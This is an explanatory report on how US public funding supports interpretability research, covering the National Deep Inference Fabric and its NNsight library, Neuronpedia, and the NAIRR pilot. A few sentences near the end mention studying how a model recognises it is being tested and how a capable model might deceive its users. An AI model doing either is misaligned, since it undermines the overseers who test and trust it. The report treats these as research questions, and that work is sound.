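# Government funding and public computing for interpretability research

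## What interpretability research needs and how governments pay for it

Interpretability researchers examine and change the internal workings of a trained AI model to learn how it computes its outputs. Developers design the training process, but the model's abilities come out of it as billions of numbers, called parameters, which nobody wrote and which can't be understood just by reading them. Researchers want to understand models well enough to watch them for signs of dangerous behaviour, correct them, and predict what they will do in new situations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) compares the usual procedure to reverse engineering an engine. Researchers take the network apart into components, propose what each component does, and then test the proposal.

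Much interpretability research needs hardware and engineering that a university group cannot afford. Governments pay for part of it through grants, computing time, shared services, open models and contracts. How much each helps depends on what an experiment requires.

### An experiment inside a model

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *NNsight and NDIF*. They give Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter model, the prompt "The truth is the". The model processes the prompt through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers, called activations, from the ones it receives. The last layer's numbers give a score to every word that could come next. Without any changes, the model continues with "truth". The researchers then run it again and, partway up the stack, set three of the activations at the last word of the prompt to 10. The remaining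 layers use the altered numbers, and the model produces "lie".

This is an intervention, an experiment that changes activations or parameters during a run to see how the output changes. Nothing else differed between the two runs, so changing the three numbers caused the new answer. Testing whether their usual function has anything to do with truth would take many more prompts.

Researchers cannot read or overwrite a model's activations through a commercial text-only interface, because the activations stay on the developer's machines and the interface has no command for accessing them. They can still prompt the model and study its behaviour, which is useful. But *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that two networks can produce the same output through different internal processes, and researchers cannot distinguish these networks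 by their text alone.

Developers have this kind of access to their own models. For example, Anthropic built an internal tool called Garçon for inspecting large models remotely. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could offer outsiders something similar without releasing their models' parameters. Until they do, outsiders have to work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and find their own hardware.

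### What the work uses up

A model's parameters have to fit in the memory of graphics processors (GPUs) before the model can run. The memory they need is the number of parameters times the bytes each parameter takes up, which is two at the common 16-bit precision.

| Parameters | Memory at two bytes each | GPUs with 80 GB | GPUs with 141 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 | 1 |
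| 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 | 6 |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 25 | 15 |

These are minimums, because a run also needs memory for its activations and the text being processed. GPUs usually come in servers, or nodes, of eight. A group studying Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of that generation, would therefore use one node of eight 141 GB GPUs, which holds 1,128 GB, or two nodes of 80 GB GPUs. A trillion-parameter model does not fit on a single node of either type. Storing each parameter in one byte halves the memory needed for the parameters but rounds the values that researchers are studying.

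Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each piece of text through only a few of many small sub-networks. This reduces computation but not memory, because the next word may require any of the experts. Routing also makes interventions harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues explain that changing an activation in one layer can change which experts the router picks in later layers, so the researcher has trouble separating the direct effect from the effect of the new route.

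Real studies take far more runs than the truth-and-lie example. In activation patching, a standard technique, the researcher runs the model on a normal prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on a corrupted version of the prompt. The researcher then repeats the corrupted run many times, putting back one saved activation each time, to find which one restores the original answer. For a model with 100 layers and a ten-word prompt, testing every layer at every word takes about a thousand short runs. While the researcher thinks between batches, the GPUs holding the model sit idle unless somebody else can use them.

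Training auxiliary models is a different kind of expense. A single activation rarely has one clear meaning, so researchers often train a second network to re-express the activations as a combination of a few more meaningful features. The best-known design is the sparse autoencoder. A more elaborate one, the cross-layer transcoder, tracks features across many layers. Barez and colleagues estimate that training cross-layer transcoders for a nine-billion-parameter model takes thousands of GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor). The model under study would take up only 18 GB, so estimates based on memory alone badly understate the computing this work needs.

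Storage needs grow quickly too. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each outputs 10,000 numbers per word. That makes a million numbers, or 2 MB, per word, so the activations for a million words would fill 2 TB, as much as the parameters of a trillion-parameter model. Researchers can save fewer layers, or they can recompute activations when needed, which saves disk space but uses more GPU-hours.

Interpretability research on large models also needs engineers. When a model is split across several GPUs, the experiment must be too, and even code that overwrites three numbers must first find the GPU that holds them. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers wrote the common techniques for a single device, which conflicts with how large models run in practice. Its software runs two of these techniques at full speed on models of up to 70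 billion parameters. The paper overstates the problem by treating the techniques as unworkable above 10 billion parameters without this software, since Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had already opened a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B. Both projects suggest that much of the barrier is software, which one team can write and others can reuse.

### What researchers study in practice

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also tried to measure how far the field lags behind the models available to it. They started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of interpretability and excluded papers that had no model experiments, were published before 2019, or used only closed models, custom models or other architectures. That left 184 papers. For each, they looked up the largest model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects that was then a standard benchmark and on which guessing earns 25%.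 In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, that model scored below 40%.

The gap in size also grew. In 2019–2020, the median open-weight model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large.

These figures warrant caution. The team that made the count was building the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service for running experiments on large models, and a wide gap strengthens the case for it. The papers all come from one review's reference list and end in 2024. A few older models had no MMLU score, so the team estimated one from their size. A larger problem is that the count shows which models researchers used but not why. The team suggests that engineering and infrastructure are part of the reason, because capable open models were available by then and most papers did not use them. But some of those researchers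 may have wanted a small model.

Newer counts cover much wider fields. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examines 18,574 academic papers that evaluate AI systems, most of them in medicine or across disciplines. On a composite index of capability, the gap between the best model available and the main model tested nearly tripled, from 7.64 points in April 2023 to 22.46 in April 2026. Papers that named only "ChatGPT" were counted as testing a 2023 model, which may exaggerate the lag. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) covers all of science and finds that in 2024 the average model built was 6.9 times larger than the average model scientists adopted. Some of that gap comes from scientists who need only a small model, such as a biologist classifying images, and not from a shortage of resources.

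Neither gives a figure for interpretability, for which there is only a general description. *Not All Attention Is Equal*, an August 2026 survey, reports that much of the detailed work is still done on small and mid-sized models. The 2024 pattern has probably persisted, but it is unclear to what extent.

### Whether the work needs large models

Small models have already been useful in interpretability research. Researchers used them to find induction heads, which are components that spot a repeated sequence and copy what followed it last time. They also worked out how the small version of GPT-2 tracks who gave what to whom, and how toy networks do modular arithmetic. Small models are cheap to run thousands of times, and when a toy model's mechanism is known, researchers can check whether a new method recovers it.

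Findings from a small model are of limited use if they don't apply to other models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that the field has no settled rules for when a result about one model applies to another. He distinguishes five things that might carry over: what a component does, when in training it appears, where it sits, how it works with other components, and which structures in the parameters produce it. He tested attention to the immediately preceding word and found that the behaviour carried over across model sizes, but larger models developed it earlier, more steeply and to a higher peak.

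*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) challenges the idea that large models are harder to interpret. Venkatesh compared two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, at six sizes from 160 million to 7 billion parameters. Attention heads, the components that move information between words, each have their own set of values in Pythia but share them in groups in Qwen2.5. Venkatesh switched heads off, most important first, and counted how many it took to destroy 80% of the model's performance on a task.

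On repeated sequences, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model needed 22 component removals and the 6.9-billion-parameter model needed 28, while Qwen2.5 needed six at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. On a shared set of factual recall questions, the Pythia models needed between 50 and 135 removals, and every Qwen2.5 model needed one. Researchers can find and study the components that perform a task if there are few of them, and by that standard the larger Qwen2.5 models were no harder to study than much smaller Pythia models.

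In the same experiments, a finding from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 would have carried over to the 7-billion version, but one from the half-billion version would have led researchers to the wrong layer. Switching off all the attention heads in the first layer cut factual accuracy by 97.2% in the 1.5-billion model and by 92.8% in the 7-billion model, but by only 36.4% in the half-billion model, which relied mainly on a later layer.

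Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data and method, so shared values may not explain the difference, and that none of the three tasks involves deception or any other behaviour that worries safety researchers. Seven billion parameters is also far fewer than 405 billion. Evidence from larger models is limited and mixed. Venkatesh cites a 2023 study by Lieberum and colleagues of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which the standard techniques still worked but the researchers only partly understood what the components they found did.

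*Not All Attention Is Equal* gives three reasons to expect difficulty at 70 billion parameters and above. The possible combinations of components across layers multiply. Larger models may pack more features into the same activations, which makes any one feature harder to isolate. Influence over a single output may also spread across more attention heads. Venkatesh's results are evidence against the third reason for models that share values, but only at sizes where the problem was not expected to be severe.

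Some abilities appear only in large models, and researchers can't study the mechanism behind an ability in a model that lacks it. This limitation is shrinking as smaller models become more capable, but it remains.

On this evidence, small models are good enough for inventing methods and for much basic science, but they cannot establish what a particular large model is doing. Researchers have to check that on the large model itself, which may take far less computing than the work that led up to it. Even generous access would not make every method feasible. According to Barez and colleagues, fine-grained methods can demand more computing than is practical for frontier models, while methods that need little computing, such as probes (simple classifiers that read activations), give only a coarse picture. Public access to large models is still needed, but the need is narrower than the 60.6% figure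 might suggest. Barez and colleagues also caution that funders should estimate how much safety the same money would buy elsewhere before investing heavily in the field.

### Five ways of paying

A research grant gives a team money for a project it has proposed. The money pays for researchers and engineers, and it can buy some computing at commercial prices. A US agency that wants to stay involved in running the project uses a variant called a cooperative agreement.

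An allocation is computing time granted to a project that applies for it. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives US researchers access to computing, data and models, grants time this way. Allocations suit training auxiliary models, because training can run unattended for days. They suit exploratory interventions less well, because each group must store and load the model and write its own engineering code on machines it has for a limited time.

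A shared model service such as NDIF keeps a model loaded and runs many researchers' experiments on the same copy. The researchers share the cost of memory and engineering, but through the service they can study only the models it hosts.

Governments can also pay a team to train and publish an open model. Researchers only need downloadable parameters to run interventions. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training). Researchers need these checkpoints to study when a mechanism appears during training, as Trott does.

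In a contract programme, the agency chooses the goal, sets the technical targets and end date, and hires universities and companies to meet them. The agency has more say over the direction of the research than it would with a grant, and researchers have less.

None of these covers everything. A team may have a grant but nobody willing to lend it a node of GPUs, or 10,000 free GPU-hours but no engineer to use them.

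### The US agencies

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds university research and research computing. NSF's *Super Intelligence* page says the agency invests over $700 million a year in AI, including research institutes and workforce training. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) uses contracts to run fixed-term research programmes that aim to advance AI and apply it to national security. The Energy Department runs national laboratories and some of the country's largest supercomputers. Its main AI effort, the Genesis Mission, uses AI as a tool for other sciences. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presents the mission as a way to speed up scientific discovery.

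The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It helps industry develop voluntary standards, and it tests models for national security risks under voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI among those developers. Outside researchers currently learn little from that testing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

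The agencies' responsibilities overlap. In its *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024), the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates federal science policy, lists NSF, DARPA, the Energy Department and NIST as active in both fundamental AI research and AI safety and security. Interpretability could fall under either heading at any of the four.

Federal agencies have also been changing their vocabulary since late 2026. An executive order of 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs them to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, so the new term covers the same technology. US CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for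 Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NSF now dates its support for "super intelligence research" to the early 1960s, though the National AI Research Institutes and NAIRR keep their names. Giella found both terms on State and Energy Department pages, and anyone searching federal records for AI funding now has to try both.

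## The National Deep Inference Fabric: a shared service for studying large models

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a free, NSF-funded service that lets researchers run experiments on the internals of large open-weight models without their own GPUs. A team at Northeastern University in Boston develops it, and its GPUs are at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. NDIF keeps models loaded on those GPUs. Researchers write experiments on their laptops and send them to NDIF, which runs them and returns the results.

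Researchers write the experiments with NNsight, a free library from the same team. NNsight extends PyTorch, a toolkit that many AI researchers use to build models, and can also run on a researcher's own GPUs without connecting to NDIF. This makes NDIF's contribution hard to measure, because a paper that used NNsight may not have used the public service.

### One experiment, step by step

Llama 3.1 8B completes the prompt "The Louvre is located in the city of" with "Paris". To make it answer "Rome" instead, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues run that prompt together with a second one, "The Colosseum is located in the city of". Partway through the layers, they copy the activations at the last piece of the word "Colosseum" over those at the last piece of "Louvre". The remaining layers process the altered activations, and the model answers "Rome". This technique is called activation patching. The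 result suggests that the copied activations carry the information about which landmark the prompt mentions.

In NNsight, this takes a few lines of Python. The researcher names the layer, writes the copying step as an ordinary assignment, and marks the model's output with a "save" command. The same code runs on the researcher's own machine or, with one extra setting, on NDIF, so a student can develop a method on a small model and then try it on a large one.

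NNsight downloads a "meta" version of the model to the laptop. This version records only the shape of every layer, not the model's parameters. The shapes are enough to catch many mistakes before the experiment leaves the laptop, such as copying 4,000 numbers into a space for 8,000.

In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, NNsight records the researcher's lines as an intervention graph instead of running them straight away. The model's own computation is already a graph with two kinds of node. Variable nodes hold values, such as a layer's activations, and apply nodes are operations, such as the layer itself. Arrows run from each value to the operations that use it, and from each operation to the value it produces. The experiment is a second, smaller graph of the same kind, and two sets of arrows join it to the model:

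- Getters take a value from the model to an operation in the experiment. If V is the set of the model's values and A′ the set of the experiment's operations, the getters are a subset of V × A′.
- Setters take a value from the experiment back to an operation in the model. With V′ for the experiment's values and A for the model's operations, they are a subset of V′ × A.

In the experiment on landmarks, a getter reads the chosen layer's output, the experiment's code replaces the Louvre numbers with the Colosseum numbers, and a setter passes the edited output to the next layer.

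The joined graph must not contain a cycle, which is a path of arrows that leads back to where it started. So for every getter and setter in an edit, no path may run from the operation that the setter feeds to the value that the getter reads, or from the setter's value back to the getter's operation. For example, a researcher can't read the output of layer 20 and write it into layer 5 during the same run, because layer 20's output depends on layer 5. The researcher has to use two runs, saving layer 20's output in the first and writing it into layer 5 in the second. NNsight can bundle both runs into a single request, called a session, which keeps the saved value on the server between them.

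NNsight converts the finished graph to text and sends it to NDIF, where it joins a queue for the requested model. If that model is spread over several GPUs, each GPU receives the whole graph but holds only a slice of the parameters. When the experiment uses a layer's activations, the server combines them from the GPUs, performs the researcher's operations on them, splits the result up again and resumes running the model. Researchers therefore don't have to do the engineering that makes experiments on large models so laborious.

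During the run, the server deletes each intermediate value as soon as no later step needs it. It sends only the values marked with "save" back to the laptop. A careful researcher saves very little. The landmark experiment requires only one number per prompt, the difference between the model's scores for "Rome" and "Paris".

NNsight has changed a good deal since the paper. In June 2025, NDIF released a test version that accepts any code inside an experiment, and by November 2026 the library had reached version 0.8.4. According to NNsight's documentation, the library now extracts the researcher's code and runs it in a separate thread, alongside the model. When the code requests a layer's output, the thread waits until the model has computed it. The model then waits until the code requests another value or finishes. Getters and setters still describe this process fairly well. The rule against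 cycles remains as advice on the library's PyPI download page to write each step in the order in which it happens.

### Sharing one copy of a model

When many people use the same copy of a model, one person's edits must not affect another's results. NDIF's server attaches each edit to the model's computation for a single run and then removes it, so the next user gets the original model. Experiments that change parameters work on a copy of them. Some developers require people to request access to a model before downloading it, and NDIF users need the same permission because NNsight fetches the meta version from the same place.

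Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain that Anthropic's internal tool, Garçon, lets researchers run arbitrary code on the model, which makes sharing unsafe, so each user has to load a separate copy. They say NDIF's users can share a copy because an intervention graph restricts what researchers can run. The newer versions of NNsight weaken this argument. If researchers can put any code in an experiment, the graph no longer limits what they can do, and the service needs another barrier, such as a sandbox that cuts the code off from the rest of the machine.

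Users sharing a model may also have to wait, because the version tested for the paper ran experiments on the same model one after another. The team simulated between 1 and 100 people sending requests to Llama 3.1 8B at the same time, each with a prompt of up to 24 words and a request for the activations of one random layer. The median response time grew roughly in line with the number of users, and response times became less predictable. The team planned to shorten the queue by combining several users' experiments into a single pass through the model. NDIF's *The Fabric* now describes researchers as sharing models "simultaneously", though that could also describe a fast-moving queue of jobs that each last a fraction of a second.

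These requests were very light. A researcher who trains a probe for an hour would hold up such a queue for much longer. NDIF has not published waiting times from real use.

### Speed

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with a private node of four H100 GPUs by running activation patching on one batch of 32 examples of indirect object identification. In this task, the model has to complete a sentence with the name of the recipient (for example, "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" should be followed by "Mary"). They used Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and timed loading and patching separately. The table gives their times in seconds for five of the eight sizes, with totals added.

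| Parameters | Private node: loading | Private node: patching | Private node: total | NDIF: setup | NDIF: patching | NDIF: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.24 | 0.07 | 1.31 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 1.04 |
| 2.7 billion | 1.87 | 0.12 | 1.99 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| 13 billion | 5.97 | 0.43 | 6.40 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 1.14 |
| 66 billion | 23.70 | 1.89 | 25.59 | 0.42 | 2.74 | 3.16 |

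The paper concludes that remote running is faster for models of about 3 billion parameters or more. This is true of total time, and at 66 billion parameters NDIF was eight times as fast, but only because it skips the loading step. The patching itself was slower on NDIF at every size, usually by 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, because the request and the results have to cross a network.

A researcher with a private node loads the model once and then runs many experiments. At 66 billion parameters, the private node would overtake NDIF after about 28 batches, far fewer than a thorough patching study needs. NDIF's sessions would narrow the difference because they send many runs in one request. NDIF therefore offers little extra speed to a researcher who already has four idle H100s. Most of its intended users don't have them, and the comparison leaves out the hours or days they might wait for a turn on a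 university cluster.

The team also tested NDIF against Petals, a volunteer network in which each participant's computer holds a few layers of a large model. Both systems ran on the same single-GPU server, over a connection of about 60 megabytes per second. They were about equally fast at ordinary text generation, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching because it edited the activations on the server, while Petals had to send them to the researcher's computer for editing and back. A faster connection would presumably shrink that gap.

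On local hardware, NNsight was about as fast as three other interpretability libraries, except that one of them took roughly three times as long to load models. NNsight's advantage is therefore that it gives access to NDIF and works with almost any PyTorch model. The team that built the system ran all the tests, but the design is easy to follow and the code is public.

### The award and the hardware

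NSF announced a $9 million award to Northeastern for the project. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models* lists the award as a four-year cooperative agreement from May 2024 through April 2028. NSF first obligated (legally committed) $1.6 million and had raised the total to $6.2 million by August 2025. It may have committed the remaining $2.8 million since then.

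Spread evenly, the award comes to $2.25 million a year, or about 0.3% of the $700 million that NSF invests in AI annually. The award covers the service, the library and a national training programme. NDIF has not published a breakdown, but salaries are probably a large part of the spending. Besides five professors, NDIF lists three software engineers and an outreach manager.

The full public cost is higher, because the GPUs belong to Delta, a supercomputer that NSF funds as part of its wider computing portfolio. Several researchers on the NNsight paper also had private support from Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, and one had a grant through Manifund, a platform for charitable funding.

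The original plan was to run NDIF on DeltaAI, but NDIF's site now names Delta, an older machine. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* presents DeltaAI, which was then about to open, as the ideal host, and the NNsight paper calls it NDIF's primary infrastructure. In June 2026, NDIF listed one node of eight H200 GPUs and six nodes of four A40s each, for a total of 32 GPUs. According to NCSA's *Delta Hardware and Network*, Delta has eight such H200 nodes and 100 such A40 nodes, so NDIF has an eighth of the H200 nodes and 6% of the A40 nodes.

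A facility with thirty-two GPUs is small for a whole country's researchers, and it can serve many of them only because most experiments are short. If each user needed a separate copy of Llama 3.1 405B, the H200 node could serve only one person at a time.

### The models on offer

In June 2026, NDIF marked the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 as "warm". "Hot" appears to mean loaded and ready, and "warm" to mean stored nearby, to be loaded on request. The hardware makes some arrangement like this unavoidable, because with Llama 3.1 405B loaded, the H200 node has less than half the space that DeepSeek R1 needs, even at one byte per parameter.

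The speed tests therefore apply better to the small models on this list than to the large ones. NDIF was faster because it already had the model loaded. Someone who asks for a warm model has to wait for it to load, and perhaps for another user to finish with the node. In the team's tests, a private node took 44 seconds to load Llama 3.1 70B, and the 405-billion-parameter version is almost six times as large.

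The models available through NDIF have varied. Its *Get Started* page mentions several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek R1 and refers readers to a live status page for the full list. Other parts of the site feature Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the much older GPT-J and an image generator, FLUX.1-schnell.

In September 2025, NDIF invited applications for a pilot of "hot-swapping", which was meant to eventually let users load any model from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and run experiments on it remotely. NDIF specifically encouraged researchers who study training checkpoints to apply. A service with a fixed set of models is of little use to them, because following a mechanism through training can require dozens of checkpoints that few other people will want.

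NDIF now tells users on its site that they can deploy models on demand, including checkpoints, so the pilot had some result. NDIF has not reported how many groups applied, how long a model takes to load or how it decides whose model to remove when space runs out. Heavy use of on-demand loading would undermine the purpose of the service, which is to let researchers share copies of models. If every researcher picked a different model, NDIF would be an ordinary cluster with better software.

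### Who can use it and who does

NDIF says its public computing is for researchers, teachers and students with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. *Remote Execution*, the documentation for an outside tool called lmprobe that connects to the service, describes a stricter rule, under which access is restricted to people based in the United States. NNsight has no such limit, and anyone can install NDIF's server software on their own machines because it is also open source.

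On its website, NDIF counts more than 110 published papers by researchers using "NDIF and NNsight", over 1,200 members on its Discord chat server and more than 850 stars (a kind of bookmark) on GitHub for the NNsight code. On another page, it gives figures of over 100 universities and labs and over 1,000 research citations.

None of these figures measures how many people have run an experiment on the service. Joining a chat server takes a minute, and a paper can cite NNsight just to mention that it exists. The figure for universities and labs is closer to what a funder would want, but NDIF doesn't say whether that figure covers remote users, people who installed the library, or both.

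The count of papers has the same problem. NDIF lists 32 papers under the heading "Research Using NDIF", fewer than a third of the 110. It doesn't separate papers that ran on the public GPUs from papers that used only the library, and the shorter list could be a selection. The number of papers that depended on the service could be well below 32 or somewhat above it.

Better figures should be easy to produce. Every remote user needs an account and a key, so NDIF's servers can presumably record who sent each request, which model it used and how long it ran. NDIF has not published any of the following:

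- registered or active users
- experiments run, or GPU-hours used
- use of each model, including how often anyone asks for the 405-billion-parameter Llama
- papers whose experiments ran on the service
- the share of time that the service is available

*NAIRR at 2 years*, a 2026 progress report from NDIF's funder, NSF, gives user numbers for NAIRR as a whole but not for NDIF. Its paragraph on NDIF, written almost two years into the award, is still in the future tense: the project "will provide" insights and researchers "will be able to" explore models.

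### What the service has produced

The Northeastern team's poster for neuroscientists, *NDIF*, credits the service with helping researchers study how models represent the same concept in several languages, reason about other people's beliefs and process sentences. In February 2025, a month after the release of DeepSeek R1, NDIF was hosting two smaller versions of it for ARBOR, an open collaboration on how reasoning models work. That was quick for a publicly funded facility, and few university groups could have set up the 70-billion-parameter version themselves in that time.

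It is harder to show that the research would not have happened without NDIF. Many interpretability studies use models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, which run on a single GPU. If most remote requests go to Llama 3.1 8B, NDIF mainly saves people from having to find a GPU. That is useful, especially for teaching, but falls well short of the project's stated purpose. If many requests go to the 405-billion-parameter model, NDIF enables work that very few universities could do alone. Usage figures for each model would show which is closer to the truth.

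NNsight may turn out to be the award's most widely used product. It is free, the team updates it often, and researchers anywhere can run it on their own machines. Funders often undervalue this kind of work because maintaining a library doesn't look like research. But the library existed in some form before the main service opened, so not all of its popularity is due to the NSF money.

The award called for a training programme of online modules, course materials and workshops around the country, in partnership with a network of 63 universities and colleges concerned with public-interest technology. During 2025, NDIF published tutorials that reproduce the main results of recent papers, started a weekly series of recorded talks and recruited students for a summer engineering fellowship. In October it opened a public test of Workbench, a website where people can look inside a 405-billion-parameter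 model without writing code. This could bring in linguists and psychologists who have good questions about language models but don't program.

NDIF hasn't reported how many people have completed any of this training or gone on to do research. In August 2025, it demonstrated its tools at a regional interpretability workshop at Northeastern. The organizers expected more than 200 people, but that figure covers the whole workshop, not just NDIF's demonstration. A private company, Goodfire, sponsored the event.

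### Downtime

NDIF depends on NCSA's machines, so all its users lose access when those machines go down. On 18 June 2025, according to a notice from Gregory Bauer of NCSA, both Delta and DeltaAI were to shut down for twelve hours of network maintenance. Engineers then found a fault during the final checks, and the outage lasted longer than planned. That October, a problem with the building's facilities took down all of DeltaAI and part of Delta, according to ACCESS's *System and Infrastructure Status News*, which reports on the national network of research computers.

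Two such events in a year are normal for a supercomputer. They disrupt NDIF's users more than Delta's ordinary users, who submit jobs in advance and come back later. Someone exploring a model interactively, or teaching a class with Workbench, needs an immediate response. NDIF could reduce the risk by keeping copies of its most popular small models at a second site, which would take only a few GPUs.

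### Old models and closed models

Critics could object that NDIF hosts old models. The two largest on its June list, Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's R1, came out in July 2024 and January 2025, so they were 28 and 22 months old by December 2026. Much better open-weight models now exist. NSF set up NDIF to close the gap between what researchers study and what AI can do, and hosting older models risks preserving that gap.

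Much of what interpretability researchers want to know, such as how a model recalls a fact, doesn't require the newest model. They also build on one another's results, so it helps if they all study the same model for a few years. When they need a newer one, they can in principle load it on demand. A trillion-parameter model would be a problem, though, because it would fit on NDIF's largest node only at one byte per parameter, with very little memory left for the experiment.

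The age of the models matters more for safety research. Researchers studying how a model recognises that someone is testing it, or how it plans a long task, need a model that does these things well. For these questions, the objection is right unless NDIF keeps its list of models up to date.

A second objection is that the models people worry about are closed. Hundreds of millions of people use systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and NDIF cannot host any closed model without its developer's agreement.

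How much this matters depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared scores on the MMLU exam in 2024 and found that the best closed models were ahead of the best open-weight ones. As long as closed models stay ahead, some abilities may appear in them before outsiders can study anything similar in an open-weight model.

The objection would still hold even if the scores were equal, since two models can reach the same answers in different ways. Researchers can study an open-weight model to learn how a capable model might deceive its users, but to find out whether a particular closed model does, somebody has to examine that model's internals.

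Companies could allow this by running a service like NDIF themselves, an idea that predates NDIF. *NDIF resilient ecosystem*, by Bau Lab, the Northeastern group that leads the project, traces the idea to Bucknall and Trager's 2023 proposal for "structured access". Under that proposal, outside researchers get deeper access than a chat window provides but never receive the model itself. The document sketches how several users could run experiments on a trillion-parameter model this way.

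Getting companies to take part is probably harder than building the technology. NNsight's meta version would reveal the number and size of a model's layers, which many companies keep secret, and a competitor could learn more from the activations. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also acknowledge that people could use this kind of transparency to find and exploit a model's weaknesses. A company might accept these risks for a few vetted researchers under contract, but probably not for everyone with a university login. NSF's award gives it no power to make companies take part, so NDIF will probably remain a service for open-weight models.

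### Privately funded alternatives

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, is another free service of this kind. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it, and its funders include Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, Manifund and Anthropic. It has offered programmers remote access since March 2024, shortly before NDIF's award began, and describes this as the first interpretability service of its type.

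Neuronpedia specialises in results that somebody has already computed. It holds more than five terabytes of activations and explanations, and visitors can search more than 50 million features from sparse autoencoders and similar networks. They can also strengthen a feature to see how the model's behaviour changes, or trace which features led to an answer. The stored results save researchers a lot of repeated computing. A group that wants features for Google's Gemma 3, for example, can look them up instead of training its own autoencoders.

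Neuronpedia also has models newer than any that NDIF features, including Gemma 4, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Private funding alone doesn't explain this. Most of the models on Neuronpedia have 32 billion parameters or fewer, which makes them cheap to add, and outside groups contribute many of the features. Companies also have a reason to help, since the site gives their research an audience. Several of its most prominently displayed releases come from Anthropic, one of its funders.

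The two services suit different kinds of work. Neuronpedia is best for inspecting known features or applying a standard tool. NDIF lets researchers run entirely new experiments, because they can write code that reads or changes any step of the computation, and can calculate gradients or train a small probe on the server. Neuronpedia may be moving in this direction too. In August 2026 it announced interp-engine, a general engine for running interpretability methods.

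NDIF also offers much larger models than Neuronpedia, which doesn't list Llama 3.1 405B or the full DeepSeek R1. Few philanthropic projects would keep a node of eight H200s running for anyone who wants to try an idea. Private funders already pay for good tools for small and medium-sized models, so the case for public money is strongest for custom experiments on the largest ones. NDIF labels Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 "warm", and its one H200 node can't hold both at once.

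## The National AI Research Resource: computing time for US researchers

NDIF's 32 GPUs suit short experiments on a model that is already loaded. A group that wants to train its own sparse autoencoders needs thousands of GPU-hours on machines it can use continuously for days. In the United States, it can apply for that time through NAIRR. NSF runs NAIRR as a single place to apply for time on machines that federal agencies fund and for services that companies donate, since NAIRR has no supercomputer of its own.

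### From a $2.6 billion plan to a pilot

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress called for a task force to plan the resource. In its final report in January 2023, the task force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Most of that, $2.25 billion, would have paid for computing, data and other resources. The organisation running NAIRR would have cost $55 million to $65 million a year.

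Congress did not provide the money. NSF started a much smaller pilot in January 2024, under President Biden's executive order on AI, using computers that agencies already had and contributions from companies. insideHPC's *NSF to Launch Advanced Computing National AI Research Resource Pilot* (2024) lists 11 federal agencies as launch partners, including DARPA, the Energy Department and NIST. According to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, the pilot was due to expire in January 2026. NSF continued it, and on 1 September 2026 announced an operations centre to turn the pilot into a permanent service.

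### What the calls for proposals said about interpretability

For its first few months, the pilot gave interpretability something close to first claim on its computing. In the first call for proposals, NAIRR Pilot staff gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and listed five kinds of research under that heading:

- testing and validating AI systems
- making models more accurate and reliable while controlling bias
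- increasing "the interpretability and privacy of learned models"
- making models less vulnerable to attack
- assuring that models follow societal values and safety guarantees

Proposals on healthcare, the environment and other subjects came second.

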